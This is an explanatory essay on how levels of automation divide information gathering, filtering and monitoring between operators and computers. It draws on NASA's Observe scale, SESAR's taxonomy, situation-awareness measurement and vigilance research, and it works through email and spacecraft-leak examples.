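# Who gathers, filters and monitors information at each level of automation

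## What does an operator need to know, and what work does it take to find out?

Automating information gathering means having a computer, instead of a person, collect data, choose which data matter and monitor them. Pilots, flight controllers, radiologists and intelligence analysts depend on this work because they have to understand a situation and act on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call such a person the operator.

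In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski proposed eight levels for dividing the work between human and computer. The levels range from a human who is the only source of data to a computer that gathers, filters and ranks the data and shows the human nothing. The three engineers, who worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center, wanted to know how much of each task to give to the flight-management software of a future crewed spacecraft. Their table has one column for each of four kinds of task, and the Observe scale takes its name from the heading of the information-gathering column.

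### One inbox, five kinds of work

A person in the last weeks of buying a flat might receive 200 emails in a week, of which ten are relevant to the purchase.

The mail program gathers messages by fetching them from the server, as a spacecraft's computer gathers readings from its sensors. The program is highlighting if it then puts a coloured bar beside the messages it rates as relevant and leaves all 200 in the list, and filtering if it shows 27 and moves the other 173 to a folder. Prioritising means putting the displayed messages in order of importance, with the solicitor's at the top. Monitoring means that somebody has to keep watch through the week as new messages arrive, and it includes noticing that the bank has not replied for four days. Proud and his co-authors define monitoring as "filtering, prioritizing and understanding", so it includes a good deal of thinking as well as looking.

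The program needs a rule for deciding what is relevant. These filter criteria may be a list of senders that the buyer typed in or a statistical model that a company trained on past clicks. The raw data are the 200 messages as they arrived.

Highlighting and filtering can use the same criteria and make the same mistakes, but filtering mistakes are harder to repair. If a relevant message has no coloured bar, the buyer may still come across it while scrolling through the list. To recover a message that was filtered into the folder, the buyer needs some reason to look there.

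### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

The buyer needs situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose 1995 account of the term became standard, divided it into perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brought together fourteen systematic reviews, all of which refer to her definition.

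Endsley also devised the best-known measure of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While an operator works through a scenario in a simulator, researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the displays and ask questions about the situation. They might ask an air traffic controller for the altitude of a particular aircraft (perception), which aircraft is departing from its clearance (understanding) and which two will come too close to each other within minutes (projection). They then resume the scenario and freeze it again later. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record.

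Researchers can instead ask operators how aware they feel. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which counted 38 measurement tools in the literature, reports that these self-ratings mostly do not correlate with SAGAT scores. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. If she is right, self-ratings are particularly unsuited to studying filters, because an operator who does not know that information is missing has no reason to feel unaware. Of the methods in the meta-review, freeze-and-ask questions have the most extensive evidence of validity, but the evidence for most of the other tools is thin. Researchers complain that the method is awkward to use. Each SAGAT test also depends on the researchers' judgement of what is relevant, because they must decide beforehand which facts to ask about.

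A filter acts first on perception. Suppose the solicitor writes that completion has moved from Friday to the following Thursday, and the program puts the message in the folder. The buyer doesn't perceive the change, and therefore understands the purchase to be on schedule, projects that the keys will be ready on Friday and books a removal van. Each inference is sound given what was on the screen. Endsley's scheme places the fault in perception, and the buyer would answer SAGAT questions at all three levels wrongly because of the missed message.

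Filtering can also help perception. Someone who might skim past the solicitor's message among 200 would probably notice it among 27. Whether a filter raises or lowers awareness overall depends on how many relevant items it withholds and how many the operator would have missed without it.

Some researchers think that three separate steps misdescribe what people do. In Smith and Hancock's rival account, also from 1995, expectations guide what a person looks for, and what the person finds changes those expectations, in a continuous cycle. On this view, a missing message does a second kind of harm, because a buyer who believes that everything is on schedule has less reason to look for news of a delay.

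### The four functions a computer can take over

Early scales of automation barely covered the work of gathering information. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had proposed a well-known scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that acts autonomously and ignores the human. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski pointed out that its middle levels deal with who makes a decision and how the computer carries it out. Those levels do not cover who finds the facts behind the decision.

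In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. An email program may fetch and sort all the mail but never send a reply on its own. An older autopilot holds a heading, but the crew must check whether that heading is still good.

The NASA engineers noticed that these four functions resembled the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned military strategist. Boyd wanted to disrupt an enemy's decisions, so he described how people make them. The four functions and the steps of Boyd's loop correspond as follows.

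| Boyd's loop | Function in the 2000 model | The flat buyer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | Fetching messages and picking out the relevant ones |
| Orient | Information analysis | Working out that the new date clashes with the van |
| Decide | Decision and action selection | Choosing to move the van rather than the date |
| Act | Action implementation | Sending the new booking |

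The match between NASA's categories and Endsley's is useful but somewhat loose. NASA's definition of monitoring includes "understanding", which places it under Observe, while Endsley treats understanding as a separate step after perception. Filtering is also hard to place, because deciding that a message is irrelevant requires some analysis of it.

Proud and his co-authors preferred Boyd's terms because his scheme is a loop, in which a decision can lead to a request for another observation instead of an action. An operator who finds that the facts do not fit together can ask for more, if the raw data are still available. Boyd's diagram also includes a note that orientation shapes observation, much as in Smith and Hancock's cycle. People adjust what they look for as their picture of events changes, whereas written filter criteria reflect what somebody expected to be relevant when writing them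 and stay the same until somebody revises them.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

To compare filters one needs a way of counting their errors, and the usual terms come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Suppose that the week's 200 messages fall out like this:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the program | 8 | 19 | 27 |
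| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of relevant messages that the program flags (8 out of 10, or 80%), and the miss rate is the share of relevant messages that it doesn't flag (2 out of 10, or 20%). The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant messages that it flags (19 out of 190, or 10%). The base rate is the share of all messages that are relevant (10 out of 200, or 5%).

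The buyer sees different figures from these. Only 8 of the 27 flagged messages are relevant, about 30%, even though the program's false-alarm rate is just 10%. The folder holds 173 messages, of which two are relevant, or about one in 87. A buyer who checks a dozen of them will most likely find no relevant ones and conclude that the filter works.

Both results depend on the base rate. If the account receives 2,000 messages with the same ten relevant ones among them, and the program's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, it still finds eight of the ten but also flags 199 irrelevant messages. Only about one flagged message in 26 is then worth reading. Loosening the program's criteria would catch more of the relevant messages but also cause more false alarms, and tightening them would do the reverse.

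### Three ways of leaning on the machine

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. The buyer who never opens the folder is complacent, because one in five relevant messages ends up there.

Automation bias is using a computer's output instead of searching for information oneself, so that the operator repeats the computer's omissions and errors. If the buyer treats the 27 flagged messages as the whole week's correspondence and plans the move from them alone, the plan won't account for the two messages the program missed.

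The out-of-the-loop problem is that operators become less able to notice a failure and take over when automation has been doing the work. For example, a house buyer who has let a program sort their mail for months may no longer know how often their solicitor usually writes, and so be slow to realise that a letter is overdue.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart from outside, since either can lead an operator to act on a faulty picture. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates them by the kind of error the machine makes after a run of correct performance. Following wrong advice counts as automation bias, while failing to notice that the machine gave no advice when it should have counts as complacency. A filter's omissions fall mostly under complacency, although other writers also class them as automation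 bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), adds that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency then looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than like laziness, and that decision may be reasonable if the machine rarely fails.

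### Do these terms explain anything?

Parasuraman, in *Designing automation for human use*, named mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill as the areas of human performance designers should use to judge how far to automate a function. Because designers use these terms to make choices, it matters whether the terms refer to anything beyond the bad outcomes they are supposed to explain.

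In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made three criticisms of "folk models", using complacency as their main example. They argued that these models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large concept into smaller, measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. The first two problems combine when an accident investigator attributes a missed warning to the crew's complacency, then cites the missed warning as evidence of that complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance, which an observer can record.

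In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to critics who had likened their four-function model to "abracadabra". Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and operators' own reports, and can separate these measures from measures of operator performance. In their view the constructs are falsifiable and help predict how people and machines will perform together.

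Later work allows a rough check on the claim about prediction. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised Endsley's 2019 synthesis for using statistical significance to score and select published results, which makes the link between awareness and performance look stronger than it is. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) then pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and performance, equivalent to about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings operators who scored higher on awareness may have performed slightly worse. A newer meta-analysis of 265 effects from 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association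 with performance as moderate and positive.

The defenders have the stronger argument on falsifiability, because measuring a correlation that could have been zero, and was lower than many people expected, is a test. Their argument on prediction is weaker, since an average of 0.26 gives a designer little reason to expect that a display which improves awareness will also improve results, as Bakdash and colleagues concluded. Whether the reasoning is circular depends on how a person uses the term. An investigator who infers lost awareness from the crash is reasoning in a circle, but researchers who freeze a simulator avoid this by scoring operators' answers against the simulator's record, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If they find that most operators cannot name a reading that the filter withheld, they have learned something about that filter, even if awareness in general poorly predicts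 who will do the job well.

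## Who does what at each of the eight levels?

NASA engineers wrote the Observe scale while building a prototype flight-management system called SMART (Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool). People kept asking them how autonomous such a system should be, so Proud and colleagues searched the literature through 2002. They found obstacle courses for robots, strategy games and the Turing test, which all rate a machine after it is built, but no standard method for deciding at the design stage how much of the work the machine should do.

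Apollo's computers were slow and had little memory, so flight controllers on the ground made most of the decisions. The Shuttle programme kept that arrangement largely because changing it would have cost too much. By 2003 the engineers expected computers to be good enough to allow a different division of work in a new vehicle.

### Why each function has its own scale

Giving a whole vehicle a single automation level can mislead people about what has changed. In aviation, for example, an airliner's collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it, and some people outside the cockpit concluded that the pilot was "no longer in the loop". Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, rated both arrangements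 function by function. The decision was equally automated in both, because the system chooses the manoeuvre either way. Only the execution had changed, from level 2 to level 6 on a scale that runs to 8. The crew still had to watch the manoeuvre and could take over.

Proud and colleagues gave each of Boyd's four steps its own column for a similar reason. They noted that a 5 in the Act column does not bring the same costs or training requirements as a 5 in the Orient column. Separate columns also let them describe each level in words that suit the task. "Executes after human approval" makes sense for firing an engine but not for collecting a temperature. They concluded that "autonomous" is a dangerous word, because people take it to mean that the computer is completely responsible, and that one can describe a system only by the level of each of its functions.

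Scales that rate a whole vehicle are still in use. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) proposes six levels for spacecraft, modelled on those of the car and aircraft industries, and extends them to swarms and ground stations. Such a scale shows roughly how much autonomy technology a craft carries, but two craft at the same level could differ in whether a flight controller sees the raw data.

### The eight levels

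The table restates the Observe column of 2003.

| Level | Who gathers | What the operator sees | Ranking | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human alone | Whatever the human collects | The human's own | The human alone |
| 2 | Mainly the human; the computer shadows for emergencies | Whatever the human collects | The human's own | Mainly the human; the computer shadows for emergencies |
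| 3 | The computer | All the data | None | Mainly the human |
| 4 | The computer | All the data, with relevant items highlighted | None | Not stated |
| 5 | The computer | Only the filtered data | None | Not stated |
| 6 | The computer | Only the filtered data | By the computer | Not stated |
| 7 | The computer | No data, only a "program functioning" flag | By the computer, out of sight | Not stated |
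| 8 | The computer | Nothing | By the computer, out of sight | Not stated |

Proud and colleagues group the levels into the same three bands for all four columns. The human is primary at Levels 1 and 2, the computer works with the human at Levels 3 to 5, and from Level 6 the computer works independently while the human's access to information shrinks. These bands fit the Observe column poorly, because the operator first stops seeing some of the data at Level 5, inside the middle band, and stops seeing the rest at Level 7. Proud and colleagues advise designers to compare each level with its neighbours.

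### Two hundred readings and a slow leak

Suppose a flight controller is responsible for 200 readings from a spacecraft, each with a lower and an upper limit. A pump's temperature is too high and a battery's voltage is too low. The pressure in a propellant tank, which has limits of 200 and 300 units, has fallen from 262 to 251 in the past hour. It is still well within its limits, but the drop is the first sign of a leak. Wherever the computer has to judge which readings are relevant, it selects those outside their limits.

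At Level 1 the controller collects all the information herself, perhaps by asking the crew to read out their gauges over the radio. At five seconds a reading, one round takes nearly 17 minutes. She will notice the falling pressure only if she compares one round with an earlier one. But no rule can filter out signs of the leak before she sees them, because she alone decides what matters.

At Level 2 she does the same work, but a computer shadows her in case of emergencies. The scale does not define "emergency". If the programmers reserved the alarm for immediate threats to the crew, the hot pump and the weak battery might not set it off, and the leak certainly would not at this stage.

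At level 3, the computer collects all 200 readings and shows them on the screen in plain figures, but she has to find the two that are outside their limits and the one that is drifting. A screen with only current values would show 251 for the tank, which looks normal to anyone who does not remember the 262 or have a chart of the past hour.

At Level 4 the same 200 readings appear with the pump and the battery highlighted. The colour does not show which of the two is more urgent. She can still find the tank pressure among the 198 plain readings.

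The first large change comes at Level 5, where the screen shows two readings and no longer shows the drift. If the pressure keeps falling by 11 units an hour, it will reach its lower limit in about four hours and forty minutes, and the computer will display it only after that. The engineers could shorten the wait to an hour by raising the lower limit to 240, but the computer would then also display harmless dips in pressure.

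There is still a good case for Level 5. In their questionnaire for designers, Proud and colleagues explain in one example that filtering lets a person analyse the relevant data more often or examine more parameters. In another, they describe watching a number to see whether it crosses a limit as highly mundane work, and they warn in the notes that bored people make more errors. A controller with two readings in front of her is unlikely to overlook the battery. Filtering helps her catch every fault that the rule covers, but it makes other faults harder to catch.

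At level 6, the computer also ranks the items it displays, for example by putting the battery above the pump. This helps if she can deal with only one fault at a time, but the computer ranks only what it displays, so the tank pressure is still missing.

The second large step is Level 7, where the pump and the battery also disappear from the controller's view and she sees only a flag confirming that the program is functioning. The flag doesn't show whether any readings are outside their limits, or how many. At Level 8 the flag is gone too, so she cannot tell whether the program is working or has stopped.

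Levels 7 and 8 make sense when the data are meant for another program. A spacecraft's guidance and control software runs continuously in the background, and the check for a launch-pad abort repeats on every cycle, too fast for a person to follow. The computer may also display the result of its analysis without displaying any of the data. The controller might then read "no leak detected", but she could rely on that message only if somebody had programmed the analysis to look for drifts.

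Without such a message, both levels conflict with ordinary design guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, requires at minimum that an automated system keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and tell them when it fails or degrades. A "program functioning" flag meets at most the requirement about failure, and level 8 on its own meets neither.

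### Who does the understanding?

NASA counts understanding as part of monitoring, so the human still does the understanding at Levels 2 and 3, where the human remains the main monitor. The entries for Level 4 and above do not mention a monitor. The other parts of monitoring pass to the computer, filtering at Level 5 and prioritising at Level 6, but no entry above Level 1 mentions understanding.

Understanding arguably belongs to the Orient column, where the human is responsible for interpreting the data up to Level 4. From Level 5 the computer interprets the data while the human follows along in case something goes wrong. At Level 6 the human sees all the results, and at Level 7 only those that fit a programmed context.

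This answers the objection only if designers choose the two levels together, which the scales do not require. A team could set Observe at 5 and Orient at 4, leaving the flight controller responsible for interpreting a spacecraft's state from two readings out of 200. With Observe at 8 and Orient at 4, she would be responsible for interpreting data she cannot see. Proud and colleagues do not exclude such pairs, although few results from their own trial suggest them.

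### What happened when NASA tried the method

The engineers wrote a questionnaire to choose a level for each function and applied it to SMART's functions. The purpose of NASA's tool was to prescribe levels. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan has since objected to treating levels as "a prescription for designing automation".

The published version of the questionnaire, which covers Decide functions, has 35 questions, most with five-point answers. The first half produces a trust limit, the highest level at which people would trust the function. It asks how likely an unforeseen situation is, how easily a person can understand the function and how much checking it would need. The second half produces a cost/benefit limit from questions on topics such as lines of code, the time available in flight, workload and boredom. A spreadsheet weights the answers, and the designers build to the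 lower of the two limits.

An early version combined everything into one score. The team split it after realising that a cheap and useful system is no good if operators refuse to trust it. *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007) reports that ground controllers or crews on some early NASA spacecraft blocked automated functions because they did not trust them. Trust also depends on familiarity. The questionnaire's notes describe controllers who were used to judging landing sites by velocity and never came to trust a tool that expressed a site's suitability as a single number relative to 1.

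An appendix to the 2003 paper lists results for 137 functions, including 30 Observe functions. Five of those 30 illustrate the pattern.

| Observe function | Flight phase | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad abort monitor | Before launch | 4.00 | 7.38 |
| Vehicle system monitoring | Ascent | 4.00 | 7.13 |
| Planetary environment data | Before launch | 4.00 | 6.38 |
| Deorbit burn trajectory monitor | Entry | 3.78 | 5.50 |
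| Flight rules for vehicle consumables | Before launch | 4.00 | 4.63 |

The trust limit is 4.00 for 29 of the 30 functions and 3.78 for the other. The cost/benefit limits range from 4.63 to 7.38, so the trust limit is always lower. If the team had used only the cost/benefit limits, 22 functions would have scored 5 or more, including three above 7. Because the team used the lower limit, every Observe function scored at or just below Level 4, the highest level at which the computer hides no information.

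Most of the Orient functions came out at level 5 or above. Taken at face value, the trial therefore supports having a computer interpret the data while people can still see all of it. For example, the computer might offer the flight controller a diagnosis and keep all 200 readings on the screen so that she can check it.

The scores are weak evidence for that arrangement. Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scoring, so they could not say that a 4 from the questionnaire matched a 4 on the scale. They used the results mainly to compare functions. The development team also answered the questionnaire itself, and Proud and colleagues recommended averaging the answers of several people with the right mix of backgrounds.

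The uniform trust limit of 4.00 for the Observe functions is also suspicious. Limits for the other 107 functions vary from 3.00 to 6.87, and honest answers about planetary data and about the state of a rocket in flight are unlikely to give the same score to two decimal places. The scoring method may contain a ceiling. Thirteen Orient functions have a trust limit of exactly 6.00 and none has a higher one, as a ceiling at 6 would produce. The Decide questionnaire also includes a question on whether people must be able to override the function, with a note that a "yes" limits the scale. If the Observe version had a similar rule, the 4.00 would reflect a decision the engineers made when they wrote the spreadsheet, which may have been sensible but was not tested by the trial.

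The engineers also did not regard a low trust limit as permanent. When the trust limit is lower than the cost/benefit limit, they advise designers either to build to it or to raise it to match through test projects and user education. Successful tests might well persuade a flight controller to accept a Level 5 display, but the display would still omit the tank pressure unless the tests included a slow leak and someone then changed the rule. The questionnaire partly accounts for this, since the likelihood of an unplanned situation counts towards the trust score.

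### On the ground or on board?

The 2003 scale refers throughout to "the human", who might be an astronaut or a flight controller on Earth. Proud and colleagues listed this ambiguity as something to fix, and NASA's later tool, the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT), rates automation and autonomy separately. Hart, one of the three engineers behind the original scale, defines automation as the ability of computers to perform a function without human support, and autonomy as the ability of the vehicle, including its astronauts, to perform it without external support. FLOAAT has an eight-point scale for automation, from complete human to complete computer authority, and a five-point scale for autonomy, from complete ground to complete on-board authority. Each scale has a separate version for each of the four kinds of function.

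An astronaut who reads 200 gauges without help from Earth has high autonomy and low automation. Automation is high and autonomy low if a computer in Mission Control filters the readings for a flight controller. If a computer on the spacecraft does the filtering and transmits only the two readings outside their limits, both are high, and the leak becomes harder to find. Because the other readings never left the spacecraft, the controller can see the drift only if the on-board computer stored them and she thinks to ask for them. Hart expected future missions to rely more on work done on board, since crews would be small and signals to the Moon and Mars take time.

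In 2005 NASA's Johnson Space Center tried FLOAAT on the rendezvous and docking functions of a planned spacecraft, the Crew Exploration Vehicle. Experts in each area completed the survey, and the study produced 21 requirements specifying who had the authority to decide. Hart, who had helped to create FLOAAT, then built prototypes of two planning tasks at the recommended levels and judged the recommendations "reasonably accurate". One task was to work out how long a crew could delay an engine burn, and the other was to judge whether the craft was well placed to begin its final approach. Both tasks concern decisions, so the prototypes do not show whether FLOAAT recommends suitable levels for gathering and filtering information.

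### One level for everything, or a mixture

The NASA scale is still in use. For a project on uncrewed naval vessels, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) gave each of the eight levels a name and a "loop status". The human "is the loop" at Level 1, is in the loop at Levels 2 to 4, on the loop (supervising, and able to intervene) at Levels 5 to 7, and out of the loop at Level 8.

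The first of these boundaries fits the Observe column well, because the status changes at Level 5, where the computer first leaves data out. Level 7 is called "mission delegation with veto", and the human is supposedly still supervising. That description suits the Act column, where a person can override the computer after it has acted, but it fits the Observe column badly, because there the person has only a "program functioning" flag, which is very little to base a veto on. Using one label for a whole row brings back the problem that the separate columns had solved.

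Van Tuijn and colleagues built one interface at Level 4 and another at Level 6 and showed them to two experts in naval operations, in a scenario that became more urgent in three steps. The experts had no clear preference overall and saw different strengths in each, so the team designed an interface that mixes levels and showed it to two more experts. Its Observe function is at Level 6, so the computer gathers, filters and ranks the data, but the operator can call up the details. For Orient, the operator can also open an unfiltered view with the relevant items highlighted, as at Level 4.

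The authors write that the evaluation "confirmed" the advantages of mixing levels, but that word is too strong for the opinions of four people. They acknowledge that a high level of automation in the early steps may lead operators to rely too much on the system or intervene too late.

Their design does highlight a gap in NASA's wording, which specifies what the computer displays at levels 5 and 6 but not whether the operator can retrieve the rest. A screen that shows two readings is at the same level whether or not it has a button for the other 198. With the button, the flight controller could find the falling tank pressure if something gave her a reason to press it.

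### Who sets the filter criteria?

NASA's scale also doesn't specify who set the rule. The flight controller might have chosen "outside limits" herself, or an engineer might have written it years earlier without telling her. European air traffic researchers made who sets the rule the main distinction in their own scale.

Save's team also started from the four-function model by Parasuraman and colleagues. Save recalls that they lacked a taxonomy with different levels for different functions, so they wrote one for SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. Save and Beatrice Feuerberg described it in 2012. The version in *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013) has six levels for information acquisition.

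| SESAR level | Who picks out the relevant data | Who sets the criteria | Can the user see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | The human, without any tool | The human | Yes |
| A1 | The human, with paper or other non-digital aids | The human | Yes |
| A2 | The human, though a system helps to collect the data | The human | Yes |
| A3 | The system helps the human to do so | The user, through settings | Yes |
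| A4 | The system | The designers | Yes |
| A5 | The system | The designers | No |

In the original wording, the criteria at A4 are "predefined at design level but visible to the user", while at A5 they are "not visible to the user". According to a note in brackets, computer scientists would call the A5 criteria "transparent", since in computing the word can describe something that works without the user noticing it. In discussions of automation, "transparent" usually means the opposite.

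The last three levels all give the flight controller a filtered screen, but they differ considerably in how much she knows about the filter and can change it. At A3 she can add her own rule and ask for any reading that has moved by more than 3% in an hour. The tank pressure has fallen by about 4%, so it appears as a third item alongside the pump and the battery. At A4 the screen displays the rule, "outside limits". She doesn't see the drift, but she knows that the computer isn't checking for drifts and can arrange to check for them some other way. At A5 she sees only the pump and the battery, and she cannot tell whether the computer checked for drifts and found none or never checked.

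A3 puts more of the burden on her, because she has to anticipate slow leaks and choose a threshold that does not fill the screen with harmless changes. If two controllers choose different settings, they will also see different information about the same spacecraft. Criteria fixed by designers avoid both problems but are harder to correct. Hart reports that much of the automation on the International Space Station is difficult and costly to modify, and that crews and controllers have ended up disabling or bypassing many functions.

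The SESAR scale refers to "filtering and/or highlighting", so it does not separate the two functions, which NASA puts at different levels (4 and 5). A display at A4 might hide 198 readings or none. The step from A4 to A5 is also an odd measure of automation, because the computer does the same work at both levels and only the user's knowledge of that work changes. A5 counts as "full automation" although the person still receives information, whereas at the top of NASA's scale the person receives none.

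The two scales are more useful together because NASA's levels describe how much an operator can see, and SESAR's describe whether she can know why she sees it. If a designer specifies "Level 5, A4", the flight controller will see only part of the data but will be able to read the rule used to filter it. With "Level 5, A5", she would see an identical screen but have no way to judge what is missing. Whether showing operators the rule is enough to protect them depends partly on whether it is short enough to read.

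The SESAR team tried their taxonomy on 26 automated functions from cockpits and control centres. Save found that the air traffic control functions tended to acquire and analyse information, while the aircraft functions tended to carry out actions. Questions about filtering therefore matter more for controllers, whose work is largely monitoring, planning and communicating. Save and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not representative, because it depended on which documents the team could obtain.

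One of their comparisons suggests that the best level of automation depends on conditions. Some tools for predicting conflicts between aircraft check only when the controller asks, while others raise alerts automatically. In validation reports, the automatic alerts gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the predictions were less accurate, and the on-request tools worked better because they produced fewer nuisance alerts. These tools analyse information rather than filter it, but a filter also depends on how well its rule fits the situation.

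SESAR has since adopted broader levels that describe what a future system should be able to handle. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, automation deals with flights within a predefined scope and requests supervision from a human operator when a task or situation becomes too complex for it. The roadmap also matches its levels to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's levels for AI, which depend on how much human agency and oversight remain. The system has to detect that it has left its scope before it can request supervision. A computer that checks only for readings outside their limits would not call the flight controller about a tank pressure of 251, because that reading is within its limits.

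## What do people miss while they are still the main monitor?

Operators still miss things at Levels 1 to 3 of the Observe scale, which look like the cautious choice because no filter hides anything. They tire of watching, they have more instruments than they can look at, and they come to depend on alarms that the designers meant only as a backup.

### Level 1: the long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

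Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, called the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements.

Participants detected fewer skips after the first half hour, and detection stayed at that lower level for the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. The National Academies put the fall in detections at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline afterwards. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% of the signals to about 75%. In the other two, it fell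 from around 70% to slightly above 50%. Even at the start of the session, then, observers missed about 15% to 30% of the signals.

Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. In a later experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Encouragement had less clear effects. Some of Mackworth's participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply after the only message, which came an hour in and urged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals there, but the warning made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* counts the telephone call as an interruption. It concludes that interruptions and feedback help,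 but urging people to pay attention does not. That would explain both results, because the danger-zone warning gave people a reason to concentrate without interrupting the watch.

The FAA advises designers not to make anyone do a purely monitoring task for more than 20 minutes at a time. This limit comes too late to prevent the decline in vigilance. One review that the National Academies cite found that at least half of the eventual decline occurs within the first 15 minutes. But the limit can keep operators from spending the rest of a shift less vigilant.

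### Why detections fall

A person may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, have become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or are not looking. Signal detection theory separates the first two causes by using false alarms as well as hits. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, as d′, which is the distance between the two as the observer perceives them, in standard deviations. To calculate d′, one converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first.

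Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the hit rate later falls to 75%. These invented figures illustrate what each explanation predicts.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Later, if the observer is more reluctant to report | 75% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Later, if signals have become harder to tell apart | 75% | 5% | 2.3 |
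| Later, if the observer looks away 12% of the time | 75% | 4.4% | 2.4 |

The hit rate is identical in the last three rows, so an experiment that records only hits cannot distinguish them. Looking away produces nearly the same figures as a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance, even when false alarms are counted. Many vigilance experiments also produce very few false alarms, which makes the small differences in the third column hard to measure.

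Early experiments gave conflicting results. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found greater reluctance and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using versions of the clock task, found a loss of sensitivity. More recent studies tend to find reluctance and lapses of attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies that used the same approach. The first found all three effects, but in the two later studies only reluctance and lapses reliably accompanied the decrement.

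The remedy depends on why people miss signals. Stronger signals help if sensitivity has fallen, and breaks help if people have stopped looking. Reluctance to report a signal may be a sensible response to experience. The National Academies suggest that people who start out expecting many signals learn how rare they are and adjust. In several experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. Practice with many simulated faults might help a flight controller in the same way, since a real fault may be weeks away.

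Participants in Mackworth's Clock Test only watched a single pointer, whereas a Level 1 controller actively collects data by calling for each reading. The FAA notes that people may detect failures more easily when they are actively involved than when they only watch, so Mackworth's experiments may exaggerate how fast a Level 1 operator's vigilance declines.

Evidence from more complicated displays is mixed. Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their participants missed many signals throughout. With that many sources, people may miss signals less because of fatigue than because they have so many places to look.

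### How many instruments can one person watch?

John Senders studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s by having people monitor banks of dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. His model starts from a signal's bandwidth, W, the highest frequency at which the signal varies, in cycles per second (hertz, Hz). According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, one can reconstruct such a signal from samples taken 2W times a second. Senders argued that people look at dials in line with this rule, checking faster-changing ones more often.

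The rule can be used to estimate how much of the operator's time monitoring takes. If a dial has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, its fastest cycle takes 20 seconds, and the operator must look at it twice in that time, or once every ten seconds. If each look lasts half a second, the dial takes 5% of the operator's time. For N such dials, the share is N × 2W × the length of a look in seconds, where W is the bandwidth in Hz.

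| Dials | Looks needed per second | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 100% |
| 30 | 3 | 150% |

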